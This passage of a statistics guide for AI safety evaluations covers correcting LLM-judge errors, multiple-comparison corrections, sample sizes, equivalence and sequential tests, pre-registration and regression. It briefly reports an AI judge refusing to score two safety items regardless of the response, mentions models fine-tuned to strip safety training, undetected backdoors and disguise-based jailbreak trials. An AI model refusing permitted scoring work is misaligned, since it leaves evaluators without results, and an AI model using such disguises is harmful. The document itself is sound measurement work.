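θ̂ = (p̂ + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The estimate is (0.028 − 0.01)/0.89, or 2.0%, for the first configuration and (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85, also 2.0%, for the second. It can be negative if the judge flags a smaller share of runs than its false positive rate, in which case evaluators usually report zero.

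In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

[ p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ̂² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

where n is the number of runs with only a judge's label, m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful runs that people labelled, and Se and Sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity. When harm is rare, the uncertainty about specificity dominates.

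Suppose people label another 250 random runs from each configuration. The raw judge labels put the second configuration's rate 2.0 to 5.8 percentage points above the first's. After correction, the estimated difference is about zero, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 4 points. The correction removes the false finding, but the result is too imprecise to show that two rates near 2% are similar.

If runs are clustered by scenario, the evaluator can combine the correction with a cluster bootstrap that resamples whole scenarios. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method, with papers as the clusters, when GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. Each repetition resampled whole papers and redrew GPT-5.4's sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on 164 labelled pairs.

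A related method tests one configuration against a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit into the rate that would be observed if the true rate equaled the limit. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a limit of 2% becomes 6.7%. The test must also allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average error without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator has people label a random sample of runs and subtracts their flag rate from the judge's flag rate on that sample. She then subtracts this difference from the judge's flag rate on the other runs. If the judge flags 17 of 250 labelled runs and people flag 5, the difference is 4.8 percentage points, so a judge's rate of 6.7% on the other runs is corrected to 1.9%.

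A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ:

θ̂ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other runs − judge's rate on the labelled runs)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the weight that minimises the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the original method has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples.

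The standard errors below come from applying their formulas, and those of Lee and colleagues, to the second configuration. They assume 1,000 runs with only a judge's label and 250 more with both labels. They are rough because only about five of the 250 runs would be harmful.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.6 points |
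| PPI++ | 0.8 points |

Using only the human labels would be more precise than two of the three corrections and only slightly less precise than the third, PPI++. Lee and colleagues derive when the Rogan-Gladen correction is more precise than a human-only estimate that uses the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, this happens only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, even when the judge labels unlimited runs. For a true rate of 1%, both have to be at least slightly above 0.99.

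When harm is rare, it is better to use the judge's labels to choose which runs people read. The evaluator could have people label all 67 flagged runs and a random 183 of the 933 others, and count each harmful run among the 183 about five times to represent the unflagged runs that nobody read. This also takes 250 labels, but the standard error is only about 0.5 points. The main risk is that the random 183 include none of the harmful runs that the judge missed. By the rule of three, the harm rate among the runs that the judge passed could then still be up to about 1.6%.

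Rogan-Gladen has an important advantage over prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form needs a labelled sample that represents the runs being corrected. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen remains valid when harm is more common in the labelled set than in the evaluation, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. An evaluator can therefore collect extra harmful examples for the labelled set.

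### One calibration set for two configurations

A judge's error rates can differ between configurations, so rates estimated once may not apply to all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the use of a single set of rates on exam questions with known answers. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, was poor at assessing Gemma's answers (J = 0.09) and somewhat better with Qwen's (J = 0.38).

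| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 |
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

The shared correction made the error much larger, and its interval excluded the correct value. Only PPI++ clearly got the direction right, but it overestimated the difference.

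Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and a confidence interval for the difference in J. A small difference isn't enough to justify using the same correction for both models. On the maths questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction still gave a gap of −8.9 points when the true gap was 0.3. J can also be the same for two models when the judge's error rates differ. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.60 for both systems, although their observed rates are 14 points apart. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

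### Estimating judge effects together with the main effect

Researchers at AISI proposed analysing human and model labels in one regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the result of both the model under test and the grader. Their examples use simulated scores from 1 to 10. For yes-or-no labels, a simple version is

log-odds of a harmful label = β₀ + β₁ × judge + β₂ × configuration + β₃ × judge × configuration

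where "judge" is 1 for the model judge and 0 for a human, and "configuration" is 1 for the second configuration and 0 for the first. β₂ is then the configuration's effect according to human labels. β₁ measures how much more readily the judge flags runs under the first configuration, and β₃ measures how far the judge's version of the configuration effect departs from the human one. Dubois and colleagues use terms like β₃ to check whether graders favour models from their own family. The Bayesian version gives a full distribution for each coefficient, which is useful when there are few human labels.

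Without β₃, the model would assume that the configuration has the same effect on human labels as on the judge's. Since the judge supplies most of the labels, the estimated effect would mostly reflect the judge's errors. But β₃ can be nonzero even when the judge's error rates are the same under both configurations. In the first example, where the true rates are 1% and 5%, the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change between configurations, yet the odds ratio is 5.2 with correct labels and 1.6 with the judge's. The model also needs a term for each run that has two labels, because those labels are related.

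### Runs without a score

Sometimes a judge gives no verdict. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), the judge, Claude, refused to score two of six safety items regardless of the response. Until the researchers noticed, the average covered only the other four. Claude refused the same two items for every model, so the test was narrower but did not favour any model.

Exclusions are more serious when they differ between configurations. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), a provider's moderation filter blocked 2 of 200 items for Grok alone, which could shift its rate by at most about one percentage point. A larger gap can change the conclusion of the comparison, for example if the judge fails to score 4 of 200 runs under configuration A and 30 of 200 under configuration B.

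| Treatment of unscored runs | Harmful under A | Harmful under B | Chi-squared p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 22 of 196 (11.2%) | 7 of 170 (4.1%) | 0.012 |
| Best case for B | 26 of 200 (13.0%) | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 0.0006 |
| Worst case for B | 22 of 200 (11.0%) | 37 of 200 (18.5%) | 0.034 |

The best case for B counts A's unscored runs as harmful and B's as harmless, and the worst case does the reverse. B looks significantly safer than A when the unscored runs are excluded, but significantly more dangerous in the worst case. The bounds on the difference are 17 points apart, the sum of the two unscored shares (2% and 15%). A larger evaluation with the same shares would not bring them closer together.

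The worst case is extreme, so it is useful to find how many harmful unscored runs would change the conclusion. If A's unscored runs are all harmless, the p-value rises above 0.05 once five of B's 30 unscored runs are harmful. That rate of 17%, compared with 4% among the scored runs, is plausible if the judge refuses to assess the most alarming responses.

Rerunning the judge may not recover the missing scores. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found that local judges at a temperature of 0 failed again on the same items. It also found that missing scores were concentrated in particular judges and metrics and, for one judge, in longer prompts. In the example above, the evaluator should ask people to label the 34 unscored runs, which would remove the uncertainty.

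## Many comparisons, sample size and null results

Even with correct labels and the right test, an evaluator who makes many comparisons is likely to find some differences that aren't real. Suppose she compares five configurations on six harmful behaviours. Five configurations make ten pairs, and comparing each pair on all six behaviours takes sixty tests. If all five configurations behave alike, each test still has about a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so on average about three of the sixty will be false positives. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 95%. Tests that share a configuration are related, which changes the chance of at least one false positive but not the average number.

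### Three corrections

Suppose a comparison of two configurations on six behaviours gives p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30. Five are below 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with six tests each p-value must be below 0.05/6. This keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive across the tests, at or below 5%. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer differences, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni for tests.

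The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false positives among the reported findings. With m tests, it compares the i-th smallest p-value with i × 0.05/m. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, and rejects independence for that test and every test with a smaller p-value.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
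|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.30 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Differences found | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Bonferroni and Holm are valid however the tests are related. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Whether Benjamini-Hochberg finds a difference significant also depends on which other tests are in the list. If the evaluator added six behaviours on which the configurations obviously differ, the threshold for the p-value of 0.045 would rise to 0.0458 and that difference would become significant too. Holm's conclusions about the original six would stay the same.

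Sometimes a correction changes nothing. In the 18 comparisons by Misra and colleagues, Holm's method finds the same 14 differences as the uncorrected tests.

### Which correction suits a safety question

A major worry in drug trials is that uncorrected tests will lead regulators to approve an ineffective treatment, as *Multiple Testing Problems in Pharmaceutical Statistics* (2010) explains. An evaluator who claims that a new training method reduces harm faces a similar risk. If she tests the method on six behaviours and reports the ones that improved, she should use Holm's method, because a single false positive is enough to support a false claim.

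When an evaluator is looking for harm, a false positive may only lead to some extra runs, while a missed harm may reach users. Corrections for multiple comparisons make misses more likely. With 284 independent runs under each configuration, a single test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the harm rate from 1% to 5%, but only about a 29% chance at the Bonferroni threshold for sixty tests. The US drug regulator, the FDA, makes the same point about side effects in its guidance on clinical trials. It considers corrections appropriate but adds that the risk of missing a real effect "is usually of more concern", and it accepts p-values as a way of flagging differences that deserve further attention.

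The Benjamini-Hochberg method is a reasonable choice for this kind of screening, perhaps with a false discovery rate of 10% or 20%. The evaluator can then do new runs for the flagged comparisons and apply Holm's method to only the new results. If one harm is severe enough to block a release, she could name that test in advance and run it at a threshold of 0.05, without correcting for the other comparisons.

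### What an omnibus test protects against

An omnibus test replaces the ten pairwise tests of a behaviour with one. If the evaluator compares pairs only after a significant omnibus result, she has at most about a 5% chance of reporting a difference when all five configurations are alike.

Most of this protection disappears if one configuration really differs from the others. The omnibus test will then often be significant, so she goes on to test every pair at 0.05, including the six pairs among the other four configurations. If those four are identical, there is about a 20% chance that at least one of the six pairs will show a significant difference.

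With three configurations, requiring a significant omnibus test first is enough to control false positives across the pairwise tests, because if any two configurations truly differ, at most one pair can be truly equal. In the matched example with configurations A, B and C, Cochran's Q gave p = 0.041 and the exact McNemar test for A and B gave p = 0.039. An evaluator who had planned to test pairs after a significant Q can report that A and B differ. She can't report this if she had planned to apply Holm's method to the three pairs, because 0.039 is above 0.05/3. Both plans are valid, but she has to choose one before seeing the results.

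The omnibus test also covers only one behaviour. Six independent omnibus tests have a 26% chance of at least one false positive, so the evaluator would still need to correct for testing several behaviours.

If she suspects one of the five configurations from the start, she is more likely to detect a difference by comparing it with the other four combined. With enough runs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single pair, the omnibus test would detect it about 82% of the time and this planned comparison about 94%.

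### How many runs are enough

To detect a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, at a two-sided threshold of 0.05, the number of independent runs needed under each configuration is

n = ( 1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The first square root measures the noise if the rates are equal, and the second measures it if they differ. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power (for 90% power it would be 1.28). For rates of 1% and 5%, this gives (0.473 + 0.201)²/0.04², or about 284.

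If runs are clustered and each configuration has its own scenarios, the evaluator multiplies n by the design effect. The running example has a design effect of 2.2, which raises n from 284 to about 625 runs, or 125 scenarios with five runs each.

| True rates | Independent runs per configuration | With a design effect of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 14% | 127 | 280 |
| 1% and 5% | 284 | 625 |
| 5% and 10% | 434 | 955 |
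| 0.1% and 1% | 1,060 | 2,330 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 5,100 |

The formula approximates the number of runs needed for Pearson's test. Fisher's exact test would need about 330 runs instead of 284. With the Bonferroni threshold for sixty tests, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 3.34, and Pearson's test would need about 635 runs.

For configurations that share scenarios, Miller gives a formula based on the differences in score:

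n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here n is the number of scenarios, δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across scenarios of the difference between the two true rates. Each σ² is the average variance of a single run within a scenario, and each K is the number of runs per scenario. Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect, which is useful when the set of scenarios is fixed. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run of each question to ten reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (He again uses 1/9 for ω² where his assumptions imply 1/12, which would give 12.9 and 6.8.)

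Official guidance gives evaluators little help with such calculations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of governments that includes the UK and the US. It recommends weighing statistical power against budget, but it excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most of the comparisons discussed so far measure that likelihood.

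### Planning precision from earlier results

An evaluator needs to know the design effect before she has any results. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether earlier data can predict it, specifically how much the standard deviation of a score grows when the same number of problems comes from fewer sources, such as question templates or software repositories.

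One of Qiu's datasets was GSM-Symbolic, a maths benchmark with many variants of each question template. A small maths model attempted 20 variants of each of 250 templates. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, keeping the mix of difficulty the same but varying the number of templates.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (Qiu) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval (Qiu) |
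|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

Qiu used 15 of the 100 original questions to estimate the correlation between variants and the other 85 to check the predicted spread. With a correlation of 0.74, the usual design effect predicts that ten templates with ten variants each will have √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 times the standard deviation of the most spread-out design. The median measured ratio over 20 random splits was 3.52. A more detailed formula predicted 3.49.

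The detailed formula accounts for the limited supply of templates. If an evaluation draws t of the T available sources, the variance due to the choice of sources is

(1 − t/T) × σ_b²/t

where σ_b² is the variance between sources. The most spread-out design used about half of the available templates at one difficulty level and three quarters at another, so its score varied less than the usual formula assumes.

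Whether an evaluator should include this correction depends on what she wants to claim. Qiu was estimating the score on the whole pool of problems, so the sources added no uncertainty once the evaluation included all of them. A safety evaluator usually wants to generalise to scenarios outside the pool, and 2.77 is the right figure for that purpose. Qiu also used 2.77 to widen the ordinary confidence intervals after the evaluation, and these factors raised coverage on the concentrated designs to between 93% and 98%. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates reached only 85% coverage with ten templates.

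The other main dataset, SWE-bench Verified, shows that the earlier data can come from other systems. It has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, and Qiu collected results from 129 public submissions. Ten randomly chosen submissions predicted the median ratio for the other 119 within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Three submissions predicted it nearly as well. Repositories mattered much less than maths templates (the typical correlation was about 0.04), but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. The ratio varied considerably between submissions, so the prediction is a guide to a typical system and could be quite inaccurate for an unusual one.

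A pilot can use more model calls than it saves. Qiu's maths pilot used 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation of 100 problems, so it would save calls overall only if the evaluator reused the estimate. Smaller pilots were unreliable, with prediction errors from −38% to +20% for six questions.

The widened intervals also failed for the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, with coverage as low as 76%. The same problem could affect the share of scenarios with any harmful run, since that score has the same form. Both benchmarks measure capability, and Qiu predicted the precision of single scores rather than of differences between scores. To plan a comparison on shared scenarios, an evaluator would need earlier results for two similar configurations to estimate how much the difference between them varies across scenarios.

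### A non-significant result does not show safety

Suppose the true rate of harm is 1% under an old configuration and 5% under a new one, and an evaluator makes 100 independent runs of each. Pearson's test will give a p-value above 0.05 about 63% of the time. If she treats that result as proof that the new configuration is as safe as the old one, she will usually approve the more harmful configuration. Doing fewer runs would make approval even more likely. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that a non-significant p-value is consistent with both equivalence and insufficient power.

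An equivalence test checks whether the difference between configurations is small enough to ignore. The evaluator first sets a margin Δ, the largest difference she would accept as unimportant. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least Δ in either direction, so she needs evidence to rule it out. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests whether the difference is above −Δ and whether it is below +Δ. If both tests are significant at 0.05, the evaluator concludes that the configurations are equivalent within the margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end.

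Suppose the equivalence margin is 2 percentage points and the observed rate is 5% under both configurations. With 1,000 independent runs each, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.97 points. The 90% interval is ±1.645 × 0.97, or about ±1.6 points, which lies within the margin and so establishes equivalence. With 200 runs each, the interval is about ±3.6 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence.

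These figures assume that the observed rates match exactly. If both true rates are 5%, the observed rates will usually differ a little, so 1,000 runs each would establish equivalence only about 32% of the time. An 80% chance requires about 2,030 runs each. Clustering makes equivalence harder to establish, since with 1,000 runs each, a design effect of 2.2 widens the interval to ±2.4 points.

Evaluators often care only whether the new configuration is more harmful. They can then use a non-inferiority test, which checks only the upper end of the confidence interval and needs about 1,470 independent runs per configuration for 80% power.

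The margin has to be small enough for the harm being measured. If the old rate is 0.1%, a new configuration could cause harm twenty times as often and still count as equivalent under a 2-point margin. If neither configuration produces any harm in the test runs, the simple interval has zero width and would establish equivalence at any margin. With no harm in 100 runs of each configuration, Newcombe's method gives a 90% interval of about ±2.6 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence at a 2-point margin.

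*When One Step Is Enough* (2026), a robotics study, compared success rates using a 3-point margin. It called two settings equivalent if the 90% interval was entirely inside the margin, different if it was entirely outside, and inconclusive otherwise. "Inconclusive" would also suit many safety comparisons that evaluators now report as showing no difference.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested all 28 pairs of its eight top-scoring models for equivalence, with a margin of 5 points and further checks at 3 and 7. A claim that all eight are equivalent needs no correction for multiple tests, because all 28 tests have to succeed, but a claim that some particular pair is equivalent would need one.

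An evaluator who chooses the equivalence margin after seeing the data can always pick one wide enough to show equivalence. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would satisfy, but says that these margins only rule out larger effects and don't establish equivalence. One replication with 33 observations could rule out only effects above 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper treats it as inconclusive.

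### Stopping when the result turns significant

If evaluators check results while the runs are still coming in, and stop as soon as a difference is significant, each look adds another chance of a false positive. When two configurations are identical and the evaluator stops at the first p-value below 0.05, her false positive rate is about 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of looks, she will almost certainly find a significant difference eventually. Stopping when the observed difference happens to be large also exaggerates the size of a real difference.

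One solution is to plan a fixed number of looks at the data and use a stricter threshold at each. For five looks, Pocock's rule uses a threshold of about 0.016 at each one. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts at about 0.000005 and ends at 0.041, so the evaluation stops very early only if the difference is enormous, but the test loses little power if the evaluation runs to the end.

Anytime-valid tests allow any number of unplanned looks at the data. They work like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose an evaluator runs the same scenarios under A and B and suspects that B is more harmful. As in McNemar's test, each discordant scenario is like a fair coin toss if the two rates are equal. She starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 for each scenario that is harmful only under B, and by 0.5 for each that is harmful only under A. Under the null hypothesis the bet is fair,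 so the average stake stays at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. She can therefore check it after every scenario and reject the null hypothesis if it reaches 20.

In the earlier matched example, 10 scenarios were harmful only under B and 2 only under A. The final stake is 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5² = 14.4, which is not enough. The ordinary exact test, made one-sided to match the bet, gives p = 0.019, so the freedom to stop at any time reduces power. But she can also continue, and one more scenario harmful only under B would raise the stake to 21.6.

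This bet is the likelihood ratio between a 75% chance and a 50% chance that a discordant scenario goes against B. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that such a test is equivalent to Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s without its rule for accepting the null hypothesis.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to check whether a model's behaviour has changed since an earlier audit. The test gives each prompt to both versions of the model and scores the responses, for example for toxicity. A small neural network sets the bets on the two scores. It is trained only on earlier batches, so the bets remain fair if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

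Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even for the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original. When they compared models with themselves, the false positive rate stayed below 5%. With 24 repetitions, that means at most one false positive, so the theorem is better evidence that the test controls its errors. They warn that the test isn't designed to find very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that few prompts trigger.

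Their test can also tolerate small changes, up to a limit the user sets. This limit resembles the margin in an equivalence test, but the hypotheses are reversed. The null hypothesis is that the change is within the limit, so a test that never rejects it doesn't show that the model has stayed the same.

Repeats of a scenario are also a problem for sequential tests, because a bet on the second run isn't fair if the first run reveals the likely result. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, handles related items by betting on whole episodes. A safety evaluator could do the same with whole scenarios. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes methods for choosing among many configurations, with a separate stake for each candidate.

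### Pre-registration and specification curves

The count of sixty tests assumes that the evaluator fixed her behaviours, judge and exclusion rules in advance. If she could also have chosen between two judges and three definitions of harm, she had 360 possible tests, even if she ran only sixty. Corrections can't account for choices that nobody recorded. Pre-registration addresses this by recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before data collection. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calls pre-registration virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

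Some recent studies do preregister their analyses, and their records show how often plans change. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) registered its forecasts before its researchers looked at production data for GPT-5.4 Thinking. They later corrected a coding error and an incorrectly entered rate, which was 74 incidents per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7. They also published the earlier results and labelled the final analysis as not blind to the outcomes. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical advice, lists each registered test beside what its researchers did, and includes a check they never ran. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) reports its failed predictions, including one that scores computed on two different graphics processors would agree closely in at least 95% of cases. They did so in only 37% to 41%.

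Gringras's own study, which compared models with and without scaffolds, also departed from its plan. He found that the items he had registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't measure a safety property, so he registered new items in an addendum and kept the old ones as a control. He also replaced the registered statistical model and added a sixth AI model. Pre-registration lets readers see these changes, some of which were improvements, and judge whether they could have favoured a result.

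A specification curve addresses the remaining analysis choices by repeating the analysis under many defensible combinations of them and reporting all the results. Gringras's main curve had 18 specifications, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers. A scaffold that splits each task into parts had a significant effect in all 18. A broader exploratory curve, which varied nine choices across 384 specifications, gave a less stable result for a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In the main analysis, this scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, but 74% of the exploratory specifications showed a significant improvement.

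The curve shows that the direction of this small effect depends on the analysis. The 74% is not the probability that the scaffold helps, because the 384 specifications use overlapping data and are far from independent, and adding more variants of one choice would change the percentage.

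## Regression models for several factors at once

Many safety evaluations vary several factors at once, such as the system prompt, the AI model and the benchmark. Testing every combination separately produces many small tables and many p-values to correct for multiple comparisons. A regression analyzes all the runs together and estimates the effect of each factor with the others held fixed.

### Logistic regression and the omnibus test

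The usual regression for yes-or-no outcomes is logistic regression. For prompts A, B and C, tried on several AI models and benchmarks, it is

log-odds of harm = β₀ + β₁ × B + β₂ × C + γ(model) + δ(benchmark)

B is 1 for runs under prompt B and 0 for all others, and C works the same way. Prompt A has no term because it is the reference for the other prompts. γ has a separate value for each AI model, relative to a reference model, and δ has one for each benchmark, relative to a reference benchmark. The equation uses log-odds because they can take any value, while a rate must stay between 0 and 100%. The odds ratio for C against A is e^β₂, and the equation assumes it is the same for every AI model and benchmark.

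The running example has one AI model and one pool of scenarios, so γ and δ drop out. The regression then reproduces the observed rates exactly, with β₀ = ln(4/96) = −3.18, β₁ = 1.19 and β₂ = 1.36. β₁ and β₂ correspond to odds ratios of 3.3 and 3.9.

If harm is independent of the prompt, β₁ and β₂ are both zero. The omnibus Wald test checks this with

W = β̂ᵀ V⁻¹ β̂

where β̂ contains the two estimates and V their variances and covariance. For a single coefficient, W is just the estimate divided by its standard error, squared. Here W is 5.55, and the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.062.

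Pearson's test has the same null hypothesis and gave 6.22 (p = 0.045), while the G-test gave 7.08 (p = 0.029). Both statistics, like the Wald statistic, come from this regression. Pearson's test is its score test, which estimates the noise as if the prompts shared one rate, and the G-test is its likelihood-ratio test. The Wald test estimates the noise from the separate rates, and A's log-odds are very uncertain because they are based on four harmful runs. With hundreds of harmful runs under each prompt, the three tests would nearly agree.

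The extra terms control for other factors, as the strata do in the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test. In the earlier example, where A got most of the risky scenarios, adding a term for the kind of scenario would reduce the configuration's coefficient to zero. A regression can also include several factors at once, including numerical ones such as temperature.

*Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on analysing evaluations, calls Miller's paper on error bars statistically correct but "very myopic", because generalised linear models (the family that includes logistic regression) already solve nearly every version of the problem. This is a little harsh, because the most common question is which of two configurations scores higher, and evaluators can answer it using Miller's paired differences and clustered standard errors, which require fewer assumptions than most regressions.

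### Interactions

An interaction term lets a configuration's effect differ between AI models. With two configurations and two AI models, the regression becomes

log-odds of harm = β₀ + β₁ × configuration + β₂ × model + β₃ × configuration × model

The configuration's odds ratio is e^β₁ for the reference model and e^(β₁ + β₃) for the other model, so e^β₃ is the ratio of the two odds ratios. If β₃ is zero, the odds ratio is the same for both models.

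In the high-risk trials by Charles and colleagues, the odds ratio for the literary disguise against the child disguise was 0.93 with GPT-3.5 and 3.2 with GPT-4. The ratio of the second to the first is 3.4, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 12.5 and a Wald p-value of 0.067. This is only weak evidence that the choice of disguise matters more for GPT-4.

An evaluator who splits her runs equally between two AI models needs about four times as many runs to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size. The interaction is the difference between a factor's effects on the two models, and its standard error is about twice that of the factor's average effect.

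Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. An odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 20% to about 33%. If a configuration change had these effects on two AI models, a logistic regression would show no interaction, although the change adds about one harmful run per hundred for the first model and thirteen for the second. It is therefore sensible to report each model's change in percentage points alongside the test.

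### Three treatments of clustering

Ordinary logistic regression treats all runs as independent. The simplest correction is to keep its estimates but replace its standard errors with cluster-robust ones, as described in the section on repeated runs. In the running example, the odds ratio for C against A stays at 3.9, but its 95% interval widens from 1.2–12.3 to 0.9–16. The omnibus statistic falls from 5.55 to 3.72, and p rises to 0.16.

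Generalised estimating equations (GEE), which Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced in 1986, also use the correlation when calculating the estimates. The evaluator picks a working correlation, for example that any two runs of a scenario are equally correlated. The method then solves

Σ Dᵢᵀ Vᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

Here yᵢ holds the outcomes in cluster i, pᵢ their predicted rates, Dᵢ the sensitivity of those predictions to the coefficients, and Vᵢ the variances and covariances implied by the working correlation. Suppose one scenario has 50 runs and the others have five each. Ordinary logistic regression gives the 50-run scenario ten times the weight of a five-run scenario. With a working correlation of 0.3, GEE gives it only 1.4 times the weight, because the extra runs add little information.

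GEE normally comes with cluster-robust standard errors, so a wrong working correlation reduces precision but doesn't invalidate the confidence interval when there are many clusters. In the running example, every scenario has five runs under a single prompt, and GEE gives the same estimates as ordinary logistic regression.

A random-effects model describes the clusters explicitly:

log-odds of harm = β₀ + β₁ × B + β₂ × C + u(scenario), with u drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

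Each u is a random intercept, the amount by which one scenario's log-odds differ from those of a typical scenario. A regression with both ordinary ("fixed") and random effects is called a mixed model. Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes the use of these models in defence testing, where the random intercept can represent how a system's performance on one day deviates from its overall average.

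| Method | What its odds ratio compares | What it assumes about clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster-robust errors | Average rates across all scenarios | Clusters are independent and numerous |
| GEE | Average rates across all scenarios | The same, plus a working correlation that affects only precision |
| Random effects | Rates within one scenario | The distribution of the scenario effects is right |

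### Why the odds ratios differ in meaning

Suppose half of the scenarios are mild and half are risky. Changing from configuration A to B raises the rate of harm from 10% to 50% in mild scenarios and from 50% to 90% in risky ones. The odds ratio is 9 for both types of scenario. But the average rates across all scenarios are 30% under A and 70% under B, which give an odds ratio of 5.4.

Confounding doesn't explain the gap between the two odds ratios, because both configurations face the same mix of scenarios. The risk difference is 40 points both within each group and overall, but odds ratios don't average this way. A random-effects model estimates the within-group odds ratio of 9, and the other two methods estimate the overall ratio of 5.4. The matched odds ratio of 5 in the earlier McNemar example differed from the ordinary ratio of 2.0 for the same reason.

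The gap between the odds ratio within a scenario and the odds ratio of the average rates grows with σ. When the average rate of harm is 10%, a correlation of 0.3 between runs corresponds to a σ of about 2. With that much variation, the odds ratio within a scenario would have to be about 6.4 to produce the running example's average rates of 4% and 14%, which have an odds ratio of 3.9. If one paper reports 6.4 and another reports 3.9, a reader could wrongly conclude that their results disagree.

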